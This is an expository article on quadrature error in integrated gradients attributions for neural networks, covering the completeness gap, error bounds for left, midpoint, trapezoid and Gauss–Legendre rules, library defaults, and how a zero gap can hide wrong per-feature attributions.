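# Numerical integration error and the completeness gap in integrated gradients

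## What integrated gradients computes and why it has to be approximated

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining one number that a neural network computes from an input, such as the probability it gives the label "fireboat" for a photograph. The method gives a share of that number to each feature of the input, such as a pixel value or a component of the vector that represents a word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and tried it on image classifiers, a translation system and a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target.

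Each share is an integral. For a deep network, people almost always approximate that integral by evaluating gradients at a finite number of points and adding them up, so the attributions they publish contain numerical error. Whether integrated gradients is the right way to explain a network is a separate dispute. The error is an ordinary problem of numerical analysis, except that two runs of the network are enough to find the correct total of all the shares, though not the correct value of each share.

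### Attribution and gradients

F denotes the network, reduced to one output number, and x = (x₁, …, xₙ) denotes its input. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. An attribution is a list of n numbers, one per input feature, positive where the feature raised the output and negative where the feature lowered it.

A natural starting point for measuring each feature's contribution to the output is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when feature i alone changes slightly. In a linear model, this rate is the feature's coefficient, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives a good measure of contribution. In a neural network, the rate varies between inputs, and it may be zero at the input of interest even for a feature that matters a great deal.

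Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. F rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At the input x = 2 the gradient is zero, so an attribution based on that gradient gives x no credit, even though changing x from 2 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

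A flat stretch like this, where the output has already nearly reached its final value, is called saturation, and it is common in real networks. A tutorial from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, gradually brightens a photograph of a fireboat from black to full intensity. The image classifier Inception V1 gives the full-intensity photograph a probability of about 40% for "fireboat", and the curve largely flattens once the photograph reaches 60% of its full brightness. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) has a similar plot for a later network, Inception V4, in which the output for the correct class levels off even earlier.

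### The path and the integral

Integrated gradients addresses this problem by using gradients along a path from a starting point to the input, not only at the input itself. The starting point, called the baseline and written x′, is a reference input meant to carry no signal. For images it is usually a black picture, and for text it is usually an all-zero embedding (the vector that represents a word). Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero. The choice of baseline changes the attributions, sometimes a lot, but the question of numerical error arises only after the baseline is chosen.

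From the baseline the method moves to the input in a straight line. At path position α, a fraction between 0 and 1, the network receives the input x′ + α(x − x′). With a black baseline this is the original photograph at a fraction α of its brightness. The integrated gradient of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Integrated gradients averages the partial derivative for feature i over the whole path, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from baseline to input, (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). With that factor moved inside the integral, the integrand for feature i is the partial derivative times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero, however the integral is approximated.

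For the one-variable network with baseline 0 and input 2, the point at path position α is 2α. The derivative is 1 over the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so its average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so the integrated gradient is 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the full increase in the output, whereas the gradient at the input is 0.

### Why the attributions add up

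The result in that example is no accident. Exact integrated gradients always sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property that the literature calls completeness. The derivation takes three lines. Add up the integrands of all the features:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

By the chain rule, the sum under the integral is the derivative of the output with respect to α, that is, the rate at which the output changes as one moves along the path:

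Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ (d/dα) F(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of a rate of change is the total change:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

ReLU networks have kinks, points where the derivative does not exist. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that these points make up a negligible part of the input space. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, instead require the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point on the path. The first condition does not guarantee the second, because a line has no volume in a space of many dimensions and can therefore run along a kink for its entire length. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two inputs are equal. Software still returns a gradient there by convention, but the two integrals it would be used to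 approximate are not well defined. Along most paths, the kinks are isolated points that do not affect the integrals.

Completeness matters most when people use attributions as quantities. In their molecule example, Sundararajan and colleagues report that bonded pairs of atoms account for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. Such percentages presuppose that the attributions add up to the quantity being divided. Newer methods also build on completeness. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same output difference and splits it further, among the individual routes a signal can take through a network's layers.

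More often, though, people view attributions as a picture. For a colour image, the method gives each pixel three signed numbers, one per colour channel. A heatmap combines them into a single number and shows it as brightness or colour. TensorFlow's tutorial adds their absolute values. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the numbers first and then takes the absolute value, and it caps the result at the 99th percentile so that a few extreme pixels do not dominate the colour scale. A pixel with channel attributions of 0.3, −0.3 and 0 would have a value of 0.6 in the tutorial's heatmap and 0 in the paper's. For retinal scans, Sundararajan and colleagues kept the sign and overlaid positive attributions in green and negative ones in red on a grey version of the scan. Viewers cannot tell from any of these pictures whether the attributions add up to the correct total.

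### From an integral to a weighted sum

The one-variable network has a single kink, which is easy to find by hand. A deep network may have millions of units, and as α grows, many of them switch on or off at different values of α. The partial derivative for one pixel combines the slopes of all the units between that pixel and the output, so in a ReLU network it jumps whenever a relevant unit switches. If the network also contains smooth nonlinear functions, such as the softmax that turns raw scores into probabilities, the derivative changes smoothly between jumps. There is no convenient formula for the area under such a curve.

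F is the antiderivative of the integrand summed over all features, which is why completeness holds. But calculating the attributions exactly would require an antiderivative for each feature's integrand separately, and we don't have those.

The integral can be computed exactly for piecewise-linear networks, a large class that includes networks built from ReLU and max-pooling layers with no softmax at the end. The gradient of such a network is constant between one kink and the next, so locating every kink on the path makes exact integration possible. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) worked out how to do this for networks of realistic size. They write that nobody had previously known how to compute the integral exactly for complex networks. Approximation is still the usual practice.

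It works as follows. Choose some path positions α₁, α₂, … and a weight wₖ for each, run the network at each position, take the gradient there, and form

Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × Σₖ wₖ ∂F(x′ + αₖ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the computed attribution of feature i, and IGᵢ is the exact one. A set of positions and weights is called a quadrature rule, and its number of steps, m, is the step count. The rule in the original paper uses the positions 1/m, 2/m, and so on up to 1, all with weight 1/m. Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods for PyTorch, offers that rule along with left, midpoint and trapezoid sums and a rule named Gauss–Legendre. Its default is Gauss–Legendre with 50 steps. All features share the same positions and weights, because a single gradient contains the partial derivatives for every feature.

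That sharing keeps the amount of computation manageable. To get a gradient, software runs the network forward once and then works backwards from the output through the layers, which is called backpropagation or, more generally, reverse-mode automatic differentiation. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a full gradient takes less than six times as many operations as one evaluation of the function, and typically two to three times as many. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, often about four to five times. Working forwards from the inputs instead would take a number of operations proportional to n, which is 150,528 for the photograph.

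So each step requires about one forward and one backward pass, and m steps require m times that. On the survey's typical figure, 50 steps take as much arithmetic as 100 to 150 ordinary predictions. Some rules need one more point than they have steps. For example, the trapezoid rule in TensorFlow's tutorial divides the path into 50 intervals and evaluates 51 gradients. The steps are independent, so a graphics processor can handle many at once, but memory then becomes the constraint. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists memory use as growing with the number of steps times examples times features, and the library lets users split the work into smaller batches.

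The computation is modest for one photograph, but less so for a large model and a hundred thousand inputs, or for an interactive tool whose users are waiting. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which describes such a tool for inspecting Earth-system models, notes that more steps bring the sum of the attributions closer to the output difference but make the user wait longer. People therefore have a reason to use few steps, and the usual advice of 20 to 300 gives them a wide range to choose from.

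### The completeness gap

Using too few steps causes a noticeable error even in the one-variable network. With the original rule and m = 5, the path positions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The derivative is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the computed attribution is 2 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.8, while the exact value is 1. The error arises because the kink lies at 0.5, between two sampled positions, and the sum uses a derivative of 0 from 0.4 to 0.5, where the true derivative is 1.

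Completeness exposes the shortfall without any need to know the exact integral. The completeness gap is the sum of the computed attributions minus the output difference:

δ = Σᵢ Aᵢ − (F(x) − F(x′))

Here δ = 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The output difference takes only two forward passes, so the check adds very little computation. Captum can return this quantity, which its *Integrated Gradients* reference page calls the convergence delta. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) defines it with the same sign, while *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) subtracts in the opposite order. A gap of 0.2 is serious for a probability but trivial for a score in the hundreds, so it often helps to divide the gap's absolute value by the absolute output difference. This gives the relative gap, which is 20% in this example.

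With one feature, the gap equals the error, but with two, the gap can differ from the errors in the individual attributions. A Captum tutorial, also titled *Integrated Gradients*, applies the method with 100 steps to the function ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), using x₁ = 5, x₂ = 2 as one of its inputs and a baseline of zero. Along the path, the output stays at 0 until α = 1/3 and then rises steadily to 2. The exact attributions are therefore 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3333 for x₁ and −2 × 2/3 ≈ −1.3333 for x₂. Captum computes 3.3428 and −1.3371, and reports a gap of about 0.0057.

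The per-feature error, meaning the computed attribution of one feature minus its exact integral, is about 0.0095 for x₁ and −0.0038 for x₂. These errors and the gap are all small, but the gap is smaller than the error on x₁ because errors of opposite sign partly cancel in the sum. We can see this cancellation here because the function is simple enough to work out the exact values. For an image classifier with 150,528 features, a user usually has only the computed attributions and the gap. This leaves open how far the attributions are from their exact values and how to find out.

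## Approximation rules and their errors

The error in a computed attribution depends on where the quadrature rule places its points and how the integrand varies between them. Let g(α) be the integrand for one feature, so that the feature's exact attribution is the area under g from α = 0 to α = 1. Captum offers five rules for approximating this area.

### Points and weights

Four of the rules cut the path into m equal steps. The left rule treats g as constant over each step, equal to its value at the start. The right rule, used in the original paper, takes the value at the end instead, and the midpoint rule takes the value halfway along. The trapezoid rule takes the area under a straight line between the values at the two ends of each step, so its total is the average of the left and right sums. It needs m + 1 gradients, while the other three need m.

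Gauss–Legendre quadrature uses unequally spaced positions, chosen together with their weights so that the rule is exact for polynomials of the highest possible degree. With two points, the positions are ½ ± √3/6, or about 0.211 and 0.789, and both weights are ½. With more points, the positions are closer together near the ends of the path. Neighbouring points are about 1.57/m apart in the middle, and the spacing is below 1/m only in the first and last 11% of the path.

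In this table, D₁, D₂ and D₂ₘ are the largest absolute values of the first, second and 2m-th derivatives of g along the path. The bounds hold only if those derivatives exist.

| Rule | Positions | Weights | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0, 1/m, …, (m − 1)/m | 1/m | D₁/(2m) |
| Right | 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 | 1/m | D₁/(2m) |
| Midpoint | 1/(2m), 3/(2m), …, (2m − 1)/(2m) | 1/m | D₂/(24m²) |
| Trapezoid | 0, 1/m, …, 1 | 1/m, but 1/(2m) at 0 and at 1 | D₂/(12m²) |
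| Gauss–Legendre | (1 + tₖ)/2, where the tₖ are the zeros of the Legendre polynomial Pₘ | 1/((1 − tₖ²)P′ₘ(tₖ)²) | D₂ₘ(m!)⁴/((2m + 1)((2m)!)³) |

### Smooth integrands

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) uses a Taylor argument to derive the bound for the left rule, as a first step towards spacing the points unevenly. Just after a sampled position αₖ, g(α) is approximately g(αₖ) + (α − αₖ)g′(αₖ). The left rule drops the second term, which has area g′(αₖ)h²/2 over a step of width h. With m steps of width 1/m, these areas add up to at most D₁/(2m), so doubling the number of steps halves the bound.

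*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound of L‖Δ‖²/(2m) on the error of the right rule. The bound applies to the sum over all features, so it limits the completeness gap. ‖Δ‖ is the straight-line distance from the start of the path to its end, and L caps how much the gradient can change per unit of distance. The distance is squared because a longer path gives the gradient more room to change and also multiplies the resulting error. The paper states that L is not known directly, as is usual for a trained network.

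For the midpoint rule, the linear term adds no error because its contributions from the two halves of each step cancel. The leading error therefore involves the second derivative. It is about g″h³/24 per step and adds up to at most D₂/(24m²). *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) measured this rate for a related method that credits individual agents in a simulation. With 10,000 agents and a formula for the exact answer, the relative error fell from 4.0 × 10⁻³ with 5 points to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ with 300. Using 60 times as many points cut the error by a factor of about 3,600, which matches the 1/m² rate.

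The trapezoid rule's error has the opposite sign to the midpoint rule's and is about twice as large. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Trapezium formula* gives the integral minus the sum as −h²g″(ξ)/12 on a path of length 1, where ξ is some point on the path.

Lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, introduce both the trapezoid rule and Gauss–Legendre with the integral of cos(πα/2) from 0 to 1. This integral is also the integrated gradient of F(x) = (2/π) sin(πx/2) with baseline 0 and input 1, and its exact value is 2/π ≈ 0.6366. A single trapezoid step, which samples the two ends, gives 0.5, while two-point Gauss–Legendre gives 0.6356. Both rules evaluate two gradients, but the Gauss–Legendre error is about 140 times smaller.

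Gauss–Legendre is so accurate here because both its positions and its weights can be adjusted, whereas only the weights can be adjusted in an equally spaced rule. With m positions and m weights, Gauss–Legendre has 2m free numbers, enough to make it exact for every polynomial up to degree 2m − 1, since such a polynomial has at most 2m coefficients.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, designed a graph neural network around this property. Graph neural networks work on nodes and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. This one replaces ReLU with z + θz², where θ is a learned number. Each block at most doubles the polynomial's degree, so after L blocks the output has degree at most 2ᴸ and the integrand at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre with 2ᴸ⁻¹ points then gives the exact integral.

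With four blocks, the integrand has degree at most 15, and eight points are enough to integrate it exactly. In the experiment, the completeness gap dropped at eight points to the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. The polynomial network was less accurate than a standard counterpart on four benchmarks, by under one percentage point, and slightly more accurate on a fifth. However, the number of points doubles with each added block, so ten blocks would need 512, and the guarantee does not extend to networks with ReLU units or to softmax probabilities.

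Many non-polynomial functions are analytic, meaning that a Taylor series reproduces them around every point. For these, the Gauss–Legendre error shrinks geometrically, with each added point multiplying it by roughly the same factor below 1. Numerical analysts call this spectral accuracy, and Driscoll and Braun treat Gauss–Legendre under that heading in *Spectrally accurate integration*. For F(x) = sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), with baseline 0 and input 1, each added point divides the error by about 160.

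### What a jump does to every rule

ReLU networks violate the assumption behind all these bounds, because g has no derivative where a unit switches and the gradient jumps.

The one-variable network F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) shows the effect. Take baseline 0 and, this time, input 3. The point at path position α is 3α, so the integrand is 3 up to α = 1/3 and 0 afterwards, and the exact attribution is 1. With m = 10, the left rule has four positions before the jump (0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and gives 4 × 3/10 = 1.20. The right rule (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3) and the midpoint rule (0.05, 0.15 and 0.25) each have three and give 0.90. The trapezoid rule averages the left and right results, giving 1.05. Gauss–Legendre has four positions before the jump, at about 0.013, 0.067, 0.160 and 0.283. Their weights sum to 0.352, slightly more than the correct one third, so the result is 1.06.

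Adding a step can increase the error. The midpoint rule is exact here with 12 steps because the jump falls on the boundary between two of them, but it gives 0.92 with 13 steps and 1.07 with 14. Only the worst-case error shrinks steadily as m grows, in proportion to 1/m.

No rule with m fixed positions can guarantee an error below J/(2(m + 1)) for a jump of height J. Moving the jump from one sampled position towards the next changes none of the samples, so the computed sum stays the same, but the true area changes by J times the distance moved. For some location of the jump, the error must therefore be at least half of J times the gap between the two positions. Any m points leave a gap of at least 1/(m + 1) somewhere on the path, which gives the bound.

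The midpoint and trapezoid rules come close to this limit, with a worst-case error of J/(2m). The worst-case error is J/m for the left and right rules, and nearly 0.8J/m for Gauss–Legendre when the jump lies near the middle of the path, where the rule's points are furthest apart. Gauss–Legendre can therefore be somewhat worse than the midpoint rule on a jump, although it is far better on smooth integrands.

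A deep network produces many jumps, and their errors add up, partly cancelling where the signs differ. The total error can be bounded without using derivatives. If V is the total size of all the rises and falls of g along the path, including jumps, the error is at most V/m for the left and right rules and at most V/(2m) for the midpoint and trapezoid rules.

A corner in the integrand increases the error less than a jump does. Corners arise with activation functions such as ELU (in its usual form), whose slope is continuous but bends abruptly at zero. *Asymptotic Error Analysis of Gauss Quadrature for Nonsmooth Functions* (2025) applies Gauss–Legendre to a function with such a corner, a bell curve multiplied by |x − 0.4|, using every number of points from 10 to 600. The error falls as 1/m² at worst, which is much slower than geometric convergence but matches the midpoint rule's rate on smooth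 integrands.

More generally, the convergence rate depends on how many times one can differentiate a function before the result jumps, and *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Quadratures Derived from Chebyshev Points* (2013) sorts functions this way. The integrand of a ReLU network is at the bottom of that scale because it already jumps without being differentiated. The theory for rough functions is fairly young. *On the convergence rates of Gauss and Clenshaw-Curtis quadrature* (2012) still listed the rate of Gauss quadrature as an open problem for a class of functions that includes those with corners.

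### Why kinks leave the integral intact

Jumps in the gradient make the integral harder to approximate, but it is still well defined. The area under a curve does not depend on its height at isolated points, so g can be undefined at a few positions without affecting the attribution.

Completeness also holds, because the network's output is continuous even where its slope is not. If we split the path at the points where the slope jumps, the integral of the output's rate of change over each piece is the output at the end of the piece minus the output at its start. When we add the pieces, the outputs at the split points cancel, leaving F(x) − F(x′).

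*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the attributions of a network with ReLU and max functions agree with those of its softplus approximations. Softplus is a smooth function that can approximate ReLU as closely as desired. This result does not apply to a path that runs along a kink, as in the max(x₁, x₂) example.

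A sample that lands exactly on an isolated kink changes the computed sum by at most one weight times the height of the jump. In the ReLU example with m = 12, the left rule samples the kink at α = 1/3. It gives 1.00 if the software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, the usual convention, and 1.25 if it sets the slope to 1.

### A steep stretch

A smooth integrand can still be hard to approximate. One example is F(x) = sigmoid(100(x − 0.1)) with baseline 0 and input 1. The output rises from 0.00005 to almost 1, so the exact attribution is 0.99995. Almost all of the increase happens near x = 0.1, where the output climbs from 10% to 90% over an interval 0.044 wide. The integrand is a narrow spike of height 25 and is close to zero on either side.

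With m = 10, the left, right and trapezoid rules each have one sample exactly on the peak and give 25/10, or about 2.50. The midpoint rule's nearest samples, at 0.05 and 0.15, fall on either side of the spike, where the integrand is only about 0.66, so it gives 0.13. Gauss–Legendre gives 0.29. If the spike were at 0.15, the left rule would give 0.13 and the midpoint rule 2.50. Neither of these two rules is better here, because their estimates depend on where the spike falls relative to the sample points.

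Here are the results with m = 10 for the smooth example, the ReLU example and this one:

| Rule | Cosine (exact 0.6366) | ReLU (exact 1) | Steep sigmoid (exact 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6853 | 1.20 | 2.50 |
| Right | 0.5853 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.6373 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Trapezoid (11 points) | 0.6353 | 1.05 | 2.50 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 0.6366 | 1.06 | 0.29 |

On the steep sigmoid, the left rule gives 1.32 with 20 steps, 1.06 with 30 and 1.002 with 50. Five times as many steps cut the error by a factor of about 700, whereas a 1/m rate would cut it by a factor of 5. The error falls this fast because the integrand is almost zero at both ends of the path, which makes the left sum nearly equal to the trapezoid sum. The trapezoid rule is exceptionally accurate for integrands that behave the same way at both ends. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, over a full period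 of a periodic function it is exact for sums of sines and cosines up to a frequency that rises with the number of steps. On the sigmoid, this accuracy appears only once the steps are shorter than the width of the integrand's spike.

At least a few of the points must fall inside the steep stretch before the rates 1/m and 1/m² are useful for estimating the error. Gauss–Legendre also needs points there. It converges geometrically on this function, but each added point divides the error by only about 1.2, compared with 160 for sigmoid(x).

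The derivative bounds don't help much in choosing m either. For the left rule with 50 steps, the table's bound is 9.6, while the actual error is 0.002. Bringing that bound below 0.01 would take about 48,000 steps. The bound is this loose because it is calculated as if g were at its steepest along the whole path, when g hardly changes over most of it.

### Activation functions and softmax

How fast the rules converge on a real network therefore depends on its activation functions and on the output being attributed. In a network of ReLU and max-pooling layers, if F is the logit (a class's raw score before the softmax), the integrand is constant between kinks, so all of the numerical error comes from jumps.

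Smooth activation functions such as softplus, GELU and tanh remove the jumps, so the faster rates apply in principle. In practice, a unit that switches sharply acts much like a jump until the steps are shorter than the interval over which it switches. Replacing ReLU in the one-variable network with a sharp softplus, ln(1 + e¹⁰⁰ᶻ)/100, ensures that every derivative exists, but the midpoint rule with ten steps still gives 0.90.

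A softmax at the end of a ReLU network leaves the jumps in place, adds curvature between them, and can create steep stretches of its own. With two classes, the softmax probability is the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. The steep example corresponds to a classifier whose logit difference is the linear function 100(x − 0.1). The softmax alone makes this example difficult, because attributing the logit difference instead of the probability makes the integrand 100 everywhere, so all five rules are exact with a single step.

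The documentation of Xplique, an attribution library for TensorFlow models, recommends using the layer before softmax. Feng and colleagues require this, since with a softmax the output would no longer be a polynomial. Using the logit also changes what the attributions explain, because they divide up a score that may keep rising long after the probability has levelled off.

### A bound on the gap and a test on a trained network

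In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) bound the completeness gap and also measure it. Their method replaces the straight path with a trajectory produced by a generative model. They sum the attributions with the left rule, which multiplies the gradient at the start of each step by the displacement over that step.

To derive the bound, they apply Taylor's theorem to each step. The output at the end of a step equals the output at the start, plus the gradient times the displacement, plus a remainder. The remainder is at most M/2 times the squared length of the step, where M is an upper bound on the output's curvature (the norm of its matrix of second derivatives). The intermediate outputs cancel when the steps are added, so the gap is minus the sum of the remainders. If no step is longer than ℓ/m, the gap is at most Mℓ²/(2m). On a straight path with equal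 steps, ℓ is the distance from baseline to input, and the bound has the same form as the one for the right rule in the genotype paper.

Zhang and colleagues compared the left and midpoint rules on the function F(x) = sin x₁ + … + sin x₁₀ with a baseline of zero, where the exact attribution of each feature is sin xᵢ. They drew 50,000 random inputs, used straight paths and varied the number of steps, m, from 10 to 200. On logarithmic axes, the error fell with a slope of −0.9967 for the left rule and −2.0004 for the midpoint rule, almost exactly the textbook rates of 1/m and 1/m². A sum of sines has no kinks, so the comparison tests the theory but doesn't show how much the midpoint rule reduces the error on a ReLU network, which does have them.

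They also trained a ResNet-18, an image classifier with ReLU units, on 32-by-32-pixel bird photographs and measured the gap for its logit, using only the left rule. The standard errors imply a sample of about 58 photographs.

| Steps | Mean absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.483 | 19.30% |
| 20 | 0.895 | 11.65% |
| 50 | 0.411 | 5.34% |
| 100 | 0.229 | 2.98% |
| 200 | 0.101 | 1.34% |

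Increasing the number of steps twentyfold reduced the mean gap by a factor of about 15, slightly less than the factor of 20 that a 1/m rate would give. The derivation of the bound does not explain this result, because it assumes bounded second derivatives, and those of a ReLU network are undefined at the kinks. Between kinks, the logit of a standard ResNet-18 is linear, so a step that crosses no kink adds nothing to the gap. Apart from rounding, the gap in this experiment must come from jumps in the gradient at the kinks, which also produce a rate of about 1/m.

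Zhang and colleagues chose the left rule for its simplicity and used 50 steps by default, which still left a relative gap above 5%. The midpoint rule would have taken no more computation on a straight path, but on a path from a generative model it also requires the intermediate states at which to take the gradients.

### Weights that do not add up to one

Some errors come from miscounting. The weights of a quadrature rule have to add up to 1, or the rule gets even a constant integrand wrong. Cutting the path into m steps creates m + 1 endpoints, so if a sum over k = 0, 1, …, m gives every term weight 1/m, the weights add up to 1 + 1/m.

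For the linear model F(x) = 2x with baseline 0 and input 1, the integrand is 2 everywhere and the exact attribution is 2. With m = 10 steps, the miscounted sum has eleven terms and gives 11 × 2/10 = 2.2, which is 10% too high. With m = 50, it is 2% too high. On any linear model the relative gap is exactly 1/m, whereas a correct rule has no gap, even with one step.

*IDGI* (2023), which proposes a way to remove noise from attributions of this kind, writes the sum with j running from 0 to N, which gives N + 1 terms. The extra term makes no difference there because the paper takes the limit as N goes to infinity. A programmer who dropped the limit and used steps of 1/N would sum one term too many.

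Some software has the opposite error. In Alibi, an explanation library from the company Seldon, the trapezoid option spaces n points evenly from 0 to 1, which makes n − 1 steps (*Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*). The weights should therefore be 1/(n − 1), halved at the ends, but the code uses 1/n, also halved at the ends, so the weights add up to 1 − 1/n instead of 1. According to a note in the code, Seldon copied the module from Captum. Another library with code adapted from Captum's, tdhook, has the same weights.

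The shortfall cancels the advantage of the trapezoid rule, because an error of 1/n is larger than one of 1/n². On the cosine example, eleven points with these weights give 0.578 instead of 0.635. The error is 0.059, larger than the left rule's 0.049 with ten points. On the ReLU example, the same shortfall turns 1.05 into 0.95, so the gap changes sign and stays about the same size. The shortfall scales every feature's attribution by the same factor, so the ranking of features and the pattern of a normalised heatmap do not change. An implementation can be checked for this mistake by running it on a linear model, where any gap beyond rounding error indicates a problem with the weights.

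### What the libraries use by default

Captum defaults to Gauss–Legendre with 50 steps, and the usage example in Seldon's *IntegratedGradients*, the current documentation page for Alibi, has the same settings. Xplique uses the trapezoid rule with a default of 50 points, which gives 49 steps. Its documentation describes the trapezoid rule as more accurate than a left sum, and comparisons with exact integrals support this. Vertex AI, Google Cloud's machine-learning service, requires users to set the number of steps, from 1 to 100, and suggests starting at 50. None of these pages derives 50 from an error bound.

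Gauss–Legendre converges fastest for smooth integrands, but it has no such advantage for ReLU networks. Captum's guide says the rule "approximates the fastest", although the guide's own examples use ReLU networks. In one example, the function is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)), the input is (3, 1) and the baseline is zero, and Captum reports a gap of only 0.00001. The gap is this small because the gradient's only jump on this path is at exactly α = ½. Gauss–Legendre points are symmetric about the middle, so any even number of them puts exactly half the weight on each side of the jump and gives the correct area.

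The guide's example with the input (5, 2) and 100 steps has its jump at α = 1/3, where symmetry does not reduce the error. Its gap of 0.0057 is nearly 500 times larger. A correctly weighted trapezoid rule with 100 steps would have left a gap of 0.005 in absolute value.

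## What the completeness gap measures and what it misses

The completeness gap is a single number, but the attribution for an image classifier with 150,528 input features has a separate error for each feature. How well the gap measures those errors depends on how they combine.

### The gap as a sum of errors

Let eᵢ = Aᵢ − IGᵢ be the error in the computed attribution of feature i. By completeness, the output difference in the definition of the gap equals the sum of the exact attributions, so

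δ = Σᵢ Aᵢ − Σᵢ IGᵢ = Σᵢ eᵢ

The gap is the signed sum of the per-feature errors. Errors of opposite sign cancel in it, so its absolute value is at most the sum of their absolute values:

|δ| ≤ Σᵢ |eᵢ|

If the gap is not zero and the software has computed both outputs correctly, this inequality means that at least one attribution is wrong by |δ|/n or more. Errors of any size can still be present when the gap is zero, provided they cancel. Even a large gap gives little information about which attributions are wrong. In a classifier with 150,528 features, a gap of 0.2 guarantees only that some attribution is off by at least about a millionth.

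*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* measures accuracy by the relative gap. It acknowledges that the gap is only a lower bound on the true error, but considers it a helpful proxy because very inaccurate attributions will on average have a large gap even after some cancellation. This is plausible for an average over thousands of images, but a small gap on a single image does not guarantee accurate attributions. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared against exact integrals and found attribution errors of 25–45% at step counts chosen by completeness.

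### The 2026 equivalence theorem

Feng and colleagues prove that, for a straight path and a continuously differentiable F, the completeness gap of a Riemann sum has the same absolute value as the quadrature error of the path integral.

The proof is short. Let gᵢ be the integrand for feature i, and let h be the sum of all the gᵢ. Every feature uses the same positions and weights, so the computed attributions add up to the quadrature rule applied to h:

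Σᵢ Aᵢ = Σₖ wₖ h(αₖ)

As in the derivation of completeness, the exact integral of h is the output difference. Subtracting it from both sides gives

δ = Σₖ wₖ h(αₖ) − ∫₀¹ h(α) dα

Feng and colleagues write this out for the right-endpoint rule, but the argument works for any integration rule, as long as all the features use the same one. It also applies to ReLU networks whose kinks on the path are isolated, because completeness holds for them too.

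The theorem concerns the integral of h, not the integral of each gᵢ. Feng and colleagues conclude that the gap can serve as an empirical proxy for truncation error, the error that comes from using finitely many points. This is right for the sum's truncation error, but h can be much easier to integrate than the gᵢ that sum to it. Their polynomial network has a separate guarantee for each feature because the bound on the polynomial's degree applies to every gᵢ. On a network without such a bound, an equally small gap would leave the individual attributions unverified.

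### A zero gap with wrong attributions

The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₁(x₁ − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), shows the difference. Its partial derivatives are 1 + 2x₁ − x₂ for x₁ and −x₁ for x₂. Both features equal α on the path, so the integrands are 1 + α and −α. The exact attributions are therefore 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the output difference of 1.

The left rule with one step takes the gradient at α = 0 and gives (1, 0). These attributions also add up to 1, so the gap is zero, even though both are off by 0.5 and x₂ appears to have no influence. The right rule with one step gives (2, −1), again with no gap. The two integrands add up to 1 at every point on the path, so any rule whose weights sum to one integrates their sum exactly.

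The same construction can hide an error of any size. Let

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)s(x₁)

where s is any differentiable function. On the same path, the integrands are 1 + s(α) and −s(α). If S is the exact integral of s and Q is the rule's estimate of it, the exact attributions are (1 + S, −S) and the computed ones are (1 + Q, −Q). The errors are Q − S and −(Q − S), and they always cancel.

For example, let s be the derivative of the steep sigmoid from the previous section, a spike of height 25 at 0.1 with an area of about 1. With ten steps, the results are:

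| Rule | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Left | 3.50 | −2.50 | 0 |
| Midpoint | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0 |
| Gauss–Legendre | 1.29 | −0.29 | 0 |

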